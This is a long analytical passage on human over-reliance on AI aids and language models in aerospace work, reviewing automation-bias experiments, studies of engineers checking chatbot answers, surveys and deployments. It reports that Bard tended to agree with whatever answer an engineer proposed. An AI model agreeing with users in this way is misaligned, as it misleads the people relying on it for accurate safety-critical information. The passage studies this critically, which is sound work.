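Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid, and it made no difference. This is not surprising, because the reminder appeared next to right and wrong instructions alike, so crews couldn't use it to tell which ones to check. Telling students during training that they must verify every instruction did not significantly reduce their errors either.

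One measure that helped was teaching some students about omission and commission errors, how they come about and how to avoid them. These students followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. That is a third fewer, but still 43% of the wrong instructions, and the training did not reduce omission errors. The students took the test straight after the lesson, so the result does not show how long the effect lasts.

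### What carries over to language models

Language models share the features that seem to have caused over-reliance in these experiments. They are right often enough that most checks find nothing, their users have other work to do, and they give a finished answer before users have formed their own. Checking is also harder for a mechanic, who has to open the manual and find the page, than it was for the students, who only had to look at another part of the screen. The students followed wrong instructions even with the correct gauge in view, so mechanics will probably sometimes follow a wrong torque value from a language model.

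It would be a mistake to put percentages from these experiments, such as the students' 59%, into the formula for errors left after review. The experimenters set the students' aid to fail on exactly 12 events in 100, spread over the session. A language model has no such fixed failure rate, as the gap between its scores on the A320 and on business jets showed. The experiments also did not vary how often the aid failed. The attention account predicts that people will check less as failures become rarer, but results at a 12% failure rate don't show what people would do at 1% or 0.1%.

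Free text also differs from a gauge alert because an alert makes one claim, which a single reading can refute, while a paragraph may contain ten claims, nine of them right. Okumura adds that models give fluent explanations, which make their advice more credible, and use the same voice in every subject, which leaves users who do not know the field few ways to judge the advice. Both are plausible reasons to expect more over-reliance, but Okumura's experiments tested how models respond, not how people do. An explanation can also help a reader who knows the subject, because a bad reason is sometimes easier to spot than a bad number.

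If a mechanic asks a language model about the same fault twice and gets two different repairs, the difference warns him of a possible error, which the students' aid never did. He won't see this variation if he asks only once. Two identical answers are weak evidence that the repair is right, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

Omissions are probably the worst case. The students without an aid caught 97% of the unannounced events because a needle moved into a red zone, but an engineer gets no such signal when a draft hazard analysis leaves out a software fault. A careful engineer working without the tool might miss the fault too, so we can't use the cockpit results to estimate how much of the loss would be due to the model.

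Design offices might do better than cockpits mainly because engineers have more time. A student in the experiment had ten seconds to react to a gauge before it returned to normal and the event counted as missed, while an engineer can come back to a requirement the next day or ask a specialist. But people with enough time to check do not always do so, and the pilots who chose the route between the thunderstorms did so even after looking at the alternatives. A crew reading a briefing shortly before departure mostly lacks the advantage of extra time. Experiments with language models are needed to find out how engineers use it.

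## Whether engineers notice a language model's errors

In newer experiments, researchers show people right and wrong answers from language models, or imitations of them, and count how many of each they accept. No published experiments of this kind seem to have tested aerospace engineers, technicians, pilots or dispatchers, although a small or internal study could easily go unnoticed. The ten airline technicians who tried Jo's search system chose tasks from a list, and nobody planted a wrong instruction to see whether they would catch it. The nearest evidence comes from engineering students and software engineers.

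### Counting wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

An experimenter who knows which answers are right can calculate two rates:

over-reliance rate = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

under-reliance rate = right answers rejected / all right answers

Suppose an assistant gives an engineer 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. He rejects 4 of the right answers, so his under-reliance rate is 4/80, or 5%. He accepts 12 of the wrong ones, so his over-reliance rate is 12/20, or 60%. He has accepted 76 right answers and rejected 8 wrong ones, so he has judged 84 correctly, only 4 more than if he had accepted all 100 unread. His detection rate in the formula for errors left after review is 8/20, or 40%.

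The share of correct decisions can hide large differences in safety. A more suspicious engineer who accepts 66 of the right answers and two of the wrong ones also decides correctly 84 times:

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting engineer | 76 | 12 | 5% | 60% | 84% |
| Suspicious engineer | 66 | 2 | 17.5% | 10% | 84% |
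| Accepting everything | 80 | 20 | 0% | 100% | 80% |

The suspicious engineer wastes time on 14 correct answers but misses only two errors, which is the better result when the answers are torque values for fuel couplings.

*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) notes that studies count reliance in different ways. Some ask people to answer before they see the advice, then count only the cases where their answer differs from it, because only those cases show which of the two they chose. Suppose the trusting engineer had already reached the assistant's answer on his own for 60 of the right answers and five of the wrong ones. Among the remaining cases, his under-reliance is 4/20, or 20%, and his over-reliance is 7/15, or 47%. These rates differ from the earlier ones even though his decisions are the same, so rates from the two methods are not comparable.

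Both methods also treat an answer as either right or wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a language model's output can be partly correct. An engineer who accepts a paragraph with nine true statements and one false one was right to rely on the nine and wrong to rely on the other, so for drafted documents it makes more sense to measure reliance on each statement separately.

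### What a trust rating leaves out

Asking people how far they trust a tool is much easier than planting errors and counting how many they accept, but it measures their attitude rather than their behaviour. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) notes that most research has studied trust separately from reliance, which is the behaviour. Two engineers might both rate their trust at five out of seven even though one accepts six times as many errors as the other.

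Trust ratings can help predict when people will rely too much or too little on an assistant. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had doctors diagnose invented patients with a simulated assistant and rate their trust in it after every case. When their trust was high, the doctors accepted 26% of the wrong diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the correct diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40% otherwise.

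Higher trust therefore went with accepting more advice, both correct and incorrect. If trust rises after a company installs an assistant, its engineers may be accepting more errors, rejecting fewer correct answers, or both. The company can find out only by checking which answers they accept.

### Engineering students and GPT-5.1

*Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026) is the closest study to engineering work. Deutsch and Oca first gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a set of multiple-choice questions, 20 on basic mechanics and 26 on electricity and magnetism, and repeated each question 100 times. The model answered 76% of the mechanics trials and 57% of the electricity and magnetism trials correctly. The questions were screenshots, so some failures may come from misreading a diagram.

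The errors were concentrated in certain questions. GPT-5.1 got 11 of the mechanics questions right every time and three wrong every time. On two of those three, it chose the same wrong option in all 100 trials, so asking it again would not have exposed the error.

Then 38 engineering students each judged four of GPT-5.1's solutions, each with an answer and a short rationale. The students were not allowed to use AI tools.

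| Solution | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics, wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Electricity and magnetism, wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Mechanics, right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism, right | 26 | 12 |

The students' over-reliance rate was 6/76, or 7.9%, and their under-reliance rate was 16/76, or 21.1%. (These figures contradict a sentence in the study that says the students were worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones.) The over-reliance rate was far lower than in Skitka's cockpit experiment, where students followed 65% of the wrong instructions.

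However, conditions in the survey favoured detection. Students answered a question about how well they could detect hallucinations, apparently before they saw the solutions, so they had reason to expect errors. Half the solutions were wrong, and the students had no other task. They had also studied the subject and could work out the answer themselves, whereas a mechanic has to look up a torque value. The test included only two wrong solutions, and the detection rate could have been very different with another pair. Deutsch and Oca cite research on ChatGPT's answers to programming questions in which participants missed errors in nearly 40% of cases.

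The students' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. They were highly confident in most of their judgements, correct or not, including several of the six wrong acceptances. A reviewer's confidence is therefore weak evidence that a document is free of errors.

Deutsch and Oca also report that students who used AI more frequently were less accurate at detecting hallucinations (a correlation of −0.36, p = 0.025). But they calculated this from each student's total of correct judgements, and in 16 of the 22 mistakes students had rejected a correct solution. The correlation may therefore reflect under-reliance more than missed hallucinations. It also cannot show that using AI worsens judgement, since students who find physics hard may use AI more.

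### Software engineers with a chatbot and a manual

*Take It, Leave It, or Fix It* (2024) tested 76 software engineers at Google with Bard, a chatbot that newer products have since replaced. The engineers took a ten-question exam on the company's rules for writing Java code. On half the questions, they could use only Bard at first, then revise their answer using documentation and web searches. On the other half, the order was reversed. The exam showed the correct answer after each question.

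A technician with an assistant and a maintenance manual is in a similar position. Five of the questions had answers that appeared almost word for word in the company's style guide. On these, access to documentation improved scores, especially for experts, while adding Bard made no significant difference. The other five asked for a judgement on a piece of code, and Bard helped novices with these but not experts. Looking up a torque value is like answering the style-guide questions, where documentation helped more than Bard.

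After gaining the second resource, the engineers changed 7.9% of their answers from wrong to right and 3.6% from right to wrong. Some of the right-to-wrong changes may have followed a look at the documentation, since the figures include engineers who received it second. The study does not report an over-reliance rate.

Bard alone averaged 7.5 out of ten when the researchers gave it the questions with all the options, but the engineers using it averaged only 4.89. One reason is that the exam page blocked them from copying the options, so many asked Bard whether a particular answer was correct, and it tended to agree. One engineer noticed that it agreed with every option in turn. Asking it to choose between two options worked better. A mechanic who asks an assistant to confirm that the torque is 43 newton-metres risks the same kind of agreement.

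Experts rejected Bard's advice more often than novices did, but they were just as likely to make an error by following it and less likely to use it to correct their own errors. A company therefore can't assume that its senior engineers will catch the language model errors that its junior engineers miss.

The engineers' questionnaire answers did not match how they used Bard. They rated their trust in it lower after the exam than before, yet they used it more as the exam went on, particularly the novices. They also believed that Bard made them faster, although they spent more time on questions when they used it.

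### The effort of correcting an error

The general experiments use tasks further from engineering, but some isolate a single cause. The largest is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the experiment with 2,784 participants that Bengio and colleagues cite. Participants checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers presented the figures as an AI's suggestions but had prepared them by hand, with errors typical of language models.

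Half the participants only had to mark wrong figures as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the correct figure. The extra work made the second group less willing to object to a figure, whether it was right or wrong. They made fewer corrections and missed more errors, which the study's abstract stresses, but they also raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the first group.

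If a missed error in a document is worse than a false alarm, a company could let reviewers flag a doubtful statement with one click and leave the correction to someone else. People would then spend more time on statements that turn out to be right.

The kind of error mattered much more than the extra work. Participants caught about 82% of misspelled values, such as those with two digits swapped, and 77% of values from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the accounting rules. Swapping 34 and 43 newton-metres is the kind of error that was easiest to catch, yet participants missed nearly one in five of these with the correct table on the same screen. A maintenance procedure for the wrong serial number is more like a figure that matches the table but breaks an accounting rule.

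Neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants nor three wrong suggestions at the start made a meaningful difference to performance. The early errors may have made little difference because participants did not always notice them. People with a favourable attitude to AI missed more errors than sceptics, who raised more false alarms but were more accurate overall. The researchers did not assign these attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics could explain their greater accuracy.

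### Learning whether an assistant is reliable

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn from experience which assistant to believe. Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer with some participants and the wrong answer with others. The fifth conversation measured how much participants had come to rely on the model.

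When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time and one with a bad record 21%. Without that feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that had always been right 38%, which was not a reliable difference. Participants' reliance started high and fell only when they saw evidence of errors.

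These percentages are not over-reliance rates, because the assistant's claim in the last conversation could be true or false. The model was also instructed to argue a case, unlike an assistant for maintenance manuals. But the need for feedback matters in aerospace, where feedback is often slow or absent. The crews who land on long, dry runways with a tailwind above the true limit don't find out that their manual is wrong. A company could provide feedback by planting errors in practice documents and then showing reviewers which ones they missed.

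In another of the experiments, participants relied on language models more than on human advisers (83% against 65%). But text from a language model doesn't always inspire unusual trust. In an experiment, 199 people in the United States received three obscure questions, such as which country exports the most quartz, along with either an answer from ChatGPT or an excerpt from Google's search results. They trusted the two sources about equally and followed them about equally often.

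The studies made different comparisons, so they don't contradict each other. The 199 participants read fixed text without knowing what kind of system had supplied it. Jones and colleagues let people converse with the model, and found these conversations much more persuasive than a fixed hint that stated the answer. Any extra trust may therefore come more from the conversation than from the wording. Equal ratings for ChatGPT and Google also don't show that people trust either of them to the right degree.

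### Citations and stated doubt

A link to the manual protects a technician from a language model's errors only if he opens it. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park tested whether people are more likely to open a source when the model admits doubt. Participants answered quiz questions with help from a ChatGPT assistant that cited a source for every answer. Some answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure", and some cited sources were unrelated to the answer.

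Participants opened the source for 70% of the answers in which the assistant expressed doubt and 30% of the others. Once they had opened it, they accepted 58% of the answers with a relevant source and 16% of those with an irrelevant one. However, the expressions of doubt also reduced acceptance of well-sourced answers from 63% to 57%.

The effect on how often people opened sources is large, but the pilot had only six participants. The published averages also suggest that when people did not open the source, they accepted nearly all the answers with an irrelevant source but only about 60% of those with a relevant one. This is odd, because they could hardly tell the two apart without looking. The study doesn't report acceptance separately for right and wrong answers, so it gives no rate of over-reliance or under-reliance.

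The researchers also added the phrase to right and wrong answers equally often. A product would do better to show an expression of doubt mainly when its answer is likely to be wrong, because users would probably learn to ignore one that appeared every time.

### Remedies and their costs

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three changes to a model's advice. Their 400 participants attempted two difficult logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered first, received advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. The advice on the logic questions was right half the time.

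One group received the advice with a disclaimer asking them to verify it. In another group's advice, coloured highlighting marked the words to which the model had given a low probability. For a third group, the advice argued for an answer without stating it, so that readers had to work it out. The results for the logic questions count only cases in which the participant's first answer differed from the advice:

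| Advice | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 56% | 34% |
| With a disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| With the answer left unstated | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting cut over-reliance by 18 points but seems to have raised under-reliance by 14, though the rise could be due to chance (p = 0.1). If both changes are real, highlighting leads to more correct decisions only when at least 44% of the disputed advice is wrong. If only 5% is wrong, people would catch 0.9 more errors per 100 disputed cases but reject 13.3 more right answers, or about 15 for each extra error caught. That might be acceptable for a critical torque value but not for routine text. Highlighting also took readers more time and lowered their opinion of the advice.

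Leaving the answer unstated has a similar trade-off and breaks even when about 30% of the advice is wrong. It also took the most time. When people estimated the beans in a jar, it nearly doubled the time they spent on the advice relative to their own first estimate.

The disclaimer did best on the logic questions and took little extra time, but it did not clearly improve overall results on the bean jars. Each person saw it only a few times, and Bo and colleagues warn that users may stop noticing it. The word "Verify" made no difference in Skitka's longer cockpit experiment. Across all the groups on the logic questions, people gained more confidence after relying on the model wrongly than after relying on it rightly, so they had little sense of when to recheck an answer.

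Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the model's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that this reduces over-reliance but does not say by how much. Answering first is not enough by itself. Everyone in the experiment by Bo and colleagues did so, and those given unchanged advice still adopted 56% of the wrong answers that differed from their own. In the experiment by Layton and colleagues, pilots worked out their own routes first, and some still chose the route between the thunderstorms.

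Deciding first also takes time. On the logic questions, people spent longer on their own answer than on the advice. An engineer who had to write a full hazard analysis before opening the model's draft would lose most of the time the tool was meant to save. He might instead spend ten minutes listing the hazards he expects, which would at least give him a list to check the draft against for omissions. Nobody seems to have tested this shorter version.

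Counter-explanations give reasons why the model's answer could be wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason tested an assistant that showed them only when a user's trust was above eight out of ten. Over-reliance at those moments fell by 10 to 23%, without an equal rise in under-reliance. Counter-explanations helped less when the assistant always showed them. If that assistant was also overconfident, users with high trust made worse decisions than they did without counter-explanations.

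Most of these tests used a simulated assistant, but one used a small Llama model to help people with science questions. It offered counter-explanations when trust was high and supporting explanations when trust was low:

| | Without explanations | With explanations matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Under-reliance when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
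| Correct decisions when trust was high or low | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Both kinds of mistake became less common. None of the changes that Bo and colleagues tested reduced both kinds on both of their tasks. But each group had only 30 people, and those with high trust still accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers they had initially disagreed with.

Counter-explanations also take time to read, and people may skip them. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), an AI aid offered evidence on both sides of a question, but only 62.6% of participants looked at both in every round, and the aid did not markedly change how people reasoned. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem. For a maintenance assistant, a link to the exact line in the manual may therefore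 help more than a paragraph of argument.

The larger obstacle is that the assistant needs a measure of how much its user trusts it. The participants rated their trust after every problem, once they had learned the right answer. A technician would not keep giving ratings for long and often could not learn the right answer first. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the accuracy of the assistant's recent answers and similar data, but none of their methods identified moments of high or low trust well.

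Making users wait ten seconds before their final decision also reduced over-reliance when their trust was high. A ten-second message saying the AI was thinking did little for users whose trust was low. An airline could require a similar wait before a technician accepts a critical torque value, without measuring anyone's trust. But the experiment used the delay only when trust was high, so it doesn't show whether people would keep using the time to think if they had to wait on every job.

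## What surveys, deployments and incident reports show

Surveys, company announcements and incident reports are closer to the aerospace workplace than the experiments are, but they are weaker evidence about reliance. People are often wrong about their own habits, as the Google engineers' answers about Bard showed.

### What aviation professionals say about AI

In *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, Berlenga (2025) reports on a three-week EASA survey that closed in January 2024. EASA sent the survey to its network of people interested in AI, publicised it online, and received 231 valid responses. About three-quarters of the respondents worked directly with AI systems, so they were not typical of the industry.

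Respondents to EASA's survey read eight invented situations and rated their comfort, trust and acceptance from 1 to 7. In the maintenance case, a drone scans an aircraft structure made of a new material that existing inspection methods can't assess. An AI system then shows a green, amber or red light, and the respondent has to sign that the aircraft is airworthy. To measure trust, EASA asked whether this "highly condensed output" was sound enough to base a decision on.

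| Maintenance case | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Average (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 57.0% | 16.9% | 26.1% | 4.63 |
| Trust | 47.8% | 19.2% | 33.0% | 4.19 |
| Acceptance | 49.3% | 15.6% | 35.2% | 4.28 |

Berlenga describes the average trust score of 4.19 as a tendency to trust in one place and as the lack of a clear opinion in another. The second description is better because the standard error is about 0.13, which puts the average too close to the neutral 4 to count as a tendency. The respondents were also divided, as 26 of the 203 who answered felt no trust at all and 21 felt total trust.

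According to the summary, two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one of the eight cases, but the survey's count was 171 of 231, or 74%. Either figure makes respondents seem more opposed than they were, because each person had eight chances to object.

The answers about responsibility may matter more for over-reliance. Asked about a person working alongside an AI system, respondents placed the most responsibility on the organisation that deploys the system (34%) and the least on the human user (13%). For accountability, the figures were 39% and 6%. In maintenance, however, an individual signs the release. In Skitka's experiment, students who felt the aid let them hand over responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions. A mechanic who thinks the company answers for the tool's mistakes might likewise check less, though EASA didn't test this.

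None of the survey's eight cases involves a program that writes text, so the survey shows attitudes to AI in aviation generally, not to language models specifically.

*Trust in AI in Commercial Aviation Maintenance* (Miller, Holley and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 102 people in aviation maintenance between June 2025 and February 2026. About a third were technicians and about a third were managers. The questionnaire's introduction gave examples of AI such as engine diagnostics and predictive maintenance, so most respondents were probably not thinking of chatbots.

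| Question | Clearly positive | Middle answer | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust AI to assist with maintenance tasks | 37% | 42% (neutral) | 21% |
| Confident that AI decides accurately and in time | 21% | 52% (somewhat) | 28% |
| Confident that AI is safe and reliable | 28% | 38% (somewhat) | 34% |
| Would trust an AI agent to decide without them | 29% | 34% (neutral) | 36% |

Miller and colleagues report that 72% of respondents believe AI can make accurate decisions and 67% believe it is safe, but only 37% trust it. This gap, which they treat as a puzzle, comes largely from how they count the middle answers. They count "somewhat confident" as belief but don't count "neutral" as trust. If we count only the clearly positive answers, more people trust AI to assist them (37%) than are very or extremely confident in its accuracy (21%). The answer scales have different labels, so neither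 comparison is firm.

Miller and colleagues conclude that trust is too weak and that the industry needs to raise it. Their survey can't support that conclusion because it did not measure the tools' reliability, and 37% is too low only if the tools are reliable enough to warrant more trust. Nearly all respondents (96%) considered it at least somewhat important to be able to override an AI system, but an override protects an aircraft only when somebody notices that the system is wrong.

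Adjekum, Waller and Keller surveyed 271 aviation students at six US universities about chatbots. They tested how ethical use, attitudes, behaviour and learning outcomes relate to one another, not how often students check a chatbot's answers. No published survey seems to have asked aerospace engineers, technicians or pilots how they verify a language model's output.

### Software engineers who review the code but ask the model first

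The most detailed survey answers about language models come from software engineering. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors Associated with Large Language Model* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 119 practitioners in 17 countries, most of them recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Data scientists were the largest group (29%), and 62% of all participants had no formal training in AI.

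Three of the questions concerned over-reliance. When asked "Would you be comfortable using LLM-generated code in production systems without human review?", most participants answered no, and a smaller group said they would do so only for non-critical tasks. About half said they had "often" or "very often" put a language model before other resources, such as documentation or discussions with peers. A clear majority gave one of the same two answers when asked how often they had "ignored coworkers or meetings and trusted LLMs" to complete their work.

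de Souza Santos and colleagues take the answers to mean that engineers keep verifying what the model writes while consulting it before anything else. The second half of this has better support than the first. An engineer who would be uncomfortable releasing unreviewed code may still review it badly, or leave the review to a colleague. The researchers did not ask how often participants check the model's output, or against what.

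Asking the model first could also weaken the check on its answers. Some participants said they consult colleagues or documentation only when the model is unavailable. A maintenance technician who opened the manual only when the assistant was down could still review every answer, but only against his own memory.

Senior engineers were less likely than the two less experienced groups to turn to the model before documentation or peers. This may be because they know more and have less to look up. As the Google experiment showed, it does not necessarily mean that they catch more errors.

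The reported frequencies of over-reliance may be too high. For most of ten questions about addiction, more than half of the participants chose "often" or "very often", and many said they had planned to rely less on language models but failed to. Yet when they described a day without the tools in their own words, 45 mentioned slower or harder work, 35 expected little or no effect, and hardly any described a loss of control. If the fixed answers exaggerate addiction, they may exaggerate over-reliance too. The researchers present the figures as a description of this group, not an estimate for the profession.

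### Joslin's argument about critical thinking

In *AI and the Loss of Critical Thinking (A-LOC)*, an opinion article for the Royal Aeronautical Society, Joslin argues that aerospace professionals, especially new ones, have moved from using AI for an outline to letting it supply most or all of the content. He fears that people will stop practising the critical thinking that answering a research question used to require.

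Joslin, who teaches at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in the United States, supports this with a small exercise. Eight graduate students, using four different language models of their choice, asked for the most significant regulatory obstacle to the full use of uncrewed aircraft. The models mostly named the restrictions on flying beyond the pilot's line of sight, which Joslin considers a defensible answer. The students then checked the text against a list of possible faults.

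The students found no glaring falsehoods, but plenty of padding and several omissions. Some answers failed to mention that the FAA already grants waivers for limited flights of this kind, and some left out recent legislation. One answer cited two sources. The link to the first was broken, and the second had an identifier that led nowhere. When the students looked up the second source, they found that the journal existed but its archive contained no such author or title. The citation was invented, like the one in the first section of examples.

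The exercise therefore tested the models' answers, not the students' thinking. If anything, it counts slightly against Joslin's fear, because the students found the faults when they had a list that included the question "Do the sources exist?" Other results point the same way. Deutsch and Oca's students caught most of the wrong solutions, and Diemert and Weber found that checking ChatGPT's reasons made them think harder.

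But all these people knew they were supposed to look for errors, and none of the studies followed anyone for months, so a gradual loss of skill would not show up. Many professionals share the concern. In EASA's survey, the lowest comfort score (3.62) was for a case in which AI takes over an air traffic controller's role and the controller's skills fade. The survey shows how common the worry is, but not whether it is right. A better test would have engineers write a hazard analysis without a model before and after a year of using one, and compare their results with those of colleagues who had not used one. For now, Joslin's claim is a reasonable opinion, but there is no evidence for the decline itself.

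### Deployments and official drafting

Company accounts show how quickly these tools spread. GE Aerospace, the engine manufacturer, says it built an assistant called AI Wingmate for its staff. Four weeks into the project, it released the tool to a first group of 2,000 users, then prepared to launch it to all 52,000 employees. The company found that shared computing hardware was slowing the tool down, so Microsoft reserved capacity for it.

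Early feedback is a better guide to speed than to accuracy, because users notice slow answers at once but may never notice wrong ones. The number of employees with access doesn't show how many of them use the tool for technical documents. The results of the Lufthansa and EASA study, if published, would be more useful than either measure.

The clearest example in government is the US Department of Transportation's plan to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations, which could include the FAA's. According to the news organisation ProPublica, which first reported the plan, a presenter told more than 100 employees in December 2025 that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations* quotes the department's top lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, as wanting rules that are "good enough" and not necessarily perfect.

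Auto Connected Car News, which retells ProPublica's report, adds that Gemini drafted a proposed rule in minutes, but that the output often lacked legally required text. A checklist will catch such omissions because the law prescribes what the draft must contain. A complete draft with a plausible but wrong weight limit would be more dangerous.

The demonstration is not an example of an AI error in a published rule. In April 2026, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) still described the project as one the department was reportedly planning. Nobody seems to have confirmed that Gemini drafted any regulation the department has since published.

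Ascher, a lawyer at the policy organisation Governing for Impact, argues that an agency shouldn't use a language model where checking the answer takes as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can check whether a rule agrees with one court decision, but checking that it agrees with every relevant decision is much harder because it means searching for decisions the model overlooked. Similarly, an engineer can quickly compare a torque value with the manual, but confirming that a hazard analysis is complete means redoing much of it.

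Ascher also warns that review can become a formality if staff receive more text than they can read, so the reviewers' capacity should limit how much the model writes. That is a serious objection to having a model do 80% of the writing in a department that has lost thousands of employees. Ascher also suggests asking the model the same question several times and taking agreement as a reason for more confidence. This is less safe, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time, as GPT-5.1 did on two of Deutsch and Oca's mechanics questions.

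Readers could easily mistake one error about the FAA's use of ChatGPT for a hallucination. The Department of Transportation once published a list of its AI uses that included three uses of ChatGPT in the FAA's air traffic organisation: helping to write computer code, classifying incident reports and detecting delays from voice recordings. Niles reports in *No Chat GPT In The FAA* that the FAA replied that it did not use ChatGPT in any of its systems and that "the entry was made in error". The department then removed the entries.

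Nothing in Niles's account suggests that a language model wrote the official inventory, so listing a tool that the agency does not use was a record-keeping error. The error still matters to anyone looking for incidents, because other records may omit tools that are in use.

### Looking for documented cases

Two confidential reporting schemes are natural places for a case of hallucination or over-reliance to appear. NASA ASRS, the source of the reports that Hoole and Mascia's team used, publishes lessons from its reports in a monthly newsletter. CHIRP, its British counterpart, takes reports from pilots and licensed engineers and, according to its *Aviation Programme*, from technical staff in design and manufacturing. An engineer who found a requirement invented by a language model in a British aircraft design could report it to CHIRP.

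Web searches found no report from either scheme, and no accident report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, that traces an event to text from a chatbot. This is only weak evidence that no such report exists. General web searches largely miss individual reports, which sit in databases with their own search forms, and audit findings usually stay inside the company or the authority.

In the closest published example from flying, a writer for AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, had an AI tool plan a flight as an experiment. The tool gave incorrect radio frequencies for several stops. For one airport, it gave a navigation aid's frequency instead of the one pilots use to announce their positions to each other. The route also crossed several restricted areas in New Mexico. The writer says a pilot who had not also planned the flight by hand could easily have missed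 these errors. This is an anecdote about one flight plan, and no aircraft flew the route by mistake.

Invented citations have caused a well-documented scandal in law. Fortune (2023) reports that two New York lawyers had to explain to a judge why their filing in a lawsuit against an airline cited court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had used it to look for precedents and believed the cases were real. The airline was only a party to the lawsuit, so the incident is not evidence about aviation documents. It does suggest why such errors come to light in law, where opponents have every reason to look up each citation and the argument takes place in public. A hazard analysis is normally not examined by an opponent or argued over in public.

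### What a lack of confirmed cases would show

If a thorough search of all these databases also found nothing, language models may have put very few errors into approved documents, or the errors may be there but the reports don't show where they came from.

For a case to become visible, somebody has to notice the error after approval, report it, and know that a language model wrote the sentence. The last condition is the hardest to meet. The mechanic who finds that a task card says 43 newton-metres instead of 34 can report a wrong value, but the card doesn't tell him whether a planner mistyped it or a model produced it. If p is the chance that all three things happen for a given error, and N errors have reached approved documents, then

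average number of visible cases = N × p

chance of no visible case = (1 − p)^N

As a made-up example, suppose people notice 20% of the errors, report 25% of those, and identify the model in 2% of the reports. Then p, the share of all errors that end up in a report identifying the model, is 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.02, or one in a thousand.

| Errors in approved documents | Average number of visible cases | Chance of seeing none |
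|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5% |

A search that found no cases would be good evidence against 3,000 such errors, but it could hardly distinguish 100 from none. If half of the reports identified the model instead of 2%, the chance of finding no case among 100 errors would fall from 90% to about 8%, so an empty search would be quite informative. Recording how a text was written would therefore make the existing databases far more useful, even without additional reports.

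The calculation treats all errors alike, but serious ones are more likely to be discovered. Investigators read maintenance records closely after an accident, so a lack of confirmed cases is better evidence against frequent accidents than against frequent errors. Even then, they would have to trace a wrong sentence back to its first draft, which the company may not have kept. Some failures may also not have happened yet, because ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022 and a weak requirement or a poor choice of alloy can take many years to cause one.

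Errors that reviewers catch are missing from the databases for a different reason. An engineer who strikes out a false torque value has no incident to report, and the corrected draft replaces the old one. Nobody can calculate a detection rate from the public record, because it omits the errors reviewers catch and most of the ones they miss.

A company could recover some of this information by keeping the model's drafts and having two reviewers independently mark errors in a sample of them. Suppose the first reviewer finds 8 errors and the second finds 6, including 4 that the first also found. The second reviewer found half of the 8 errors, which suggests that this reviewer catches about 50% of all errors and that the sample contains about 12. Together the reviewers found 10, so about 2 remain. This estimate is too low if both reviewers miss the same subtle errors, as they probably will when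 they check the drafts against the same source.

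## What aviation authorities ask of organisations that use language models

What aviation authorities ask of companies partly determines whether they keep a model's drafts, or even record that they used a model. The authorities have published a lot about AI, but most of it covers AI built into an aviation product or service, such as camera software that helps a pilot find the runway. Few of these publications cover AI used as an office tool, such as a chatbot that an engineer uses to draft the maintenance manual for an aircraft with no AI on board. The two cases are easy to confuse because the authorities use terms such as "human oversight" and "trustworthiness" for both.

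Some tools fall between the two. A task card drafted by a model still goes through approval, but a mechanic who asks an assistant about a fault may act on the answer at once. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists troubleshooting support for maintenance among the concrete uses of AI in aviation, alongside runway detection. A company with such an assistant therefore can't assume that rules on built-in AI will never apply to it.

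### EASA's proposal for built-in AI

EASA published NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. An NPA, or notice of proposed amendment, is a draft published for public comment. EASA says this one proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The comment period ended on 10 February 2026, according to 120magl's blog post *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*. In September 2026 EASA still described the specifications as a proposal, so they are not yet binding.

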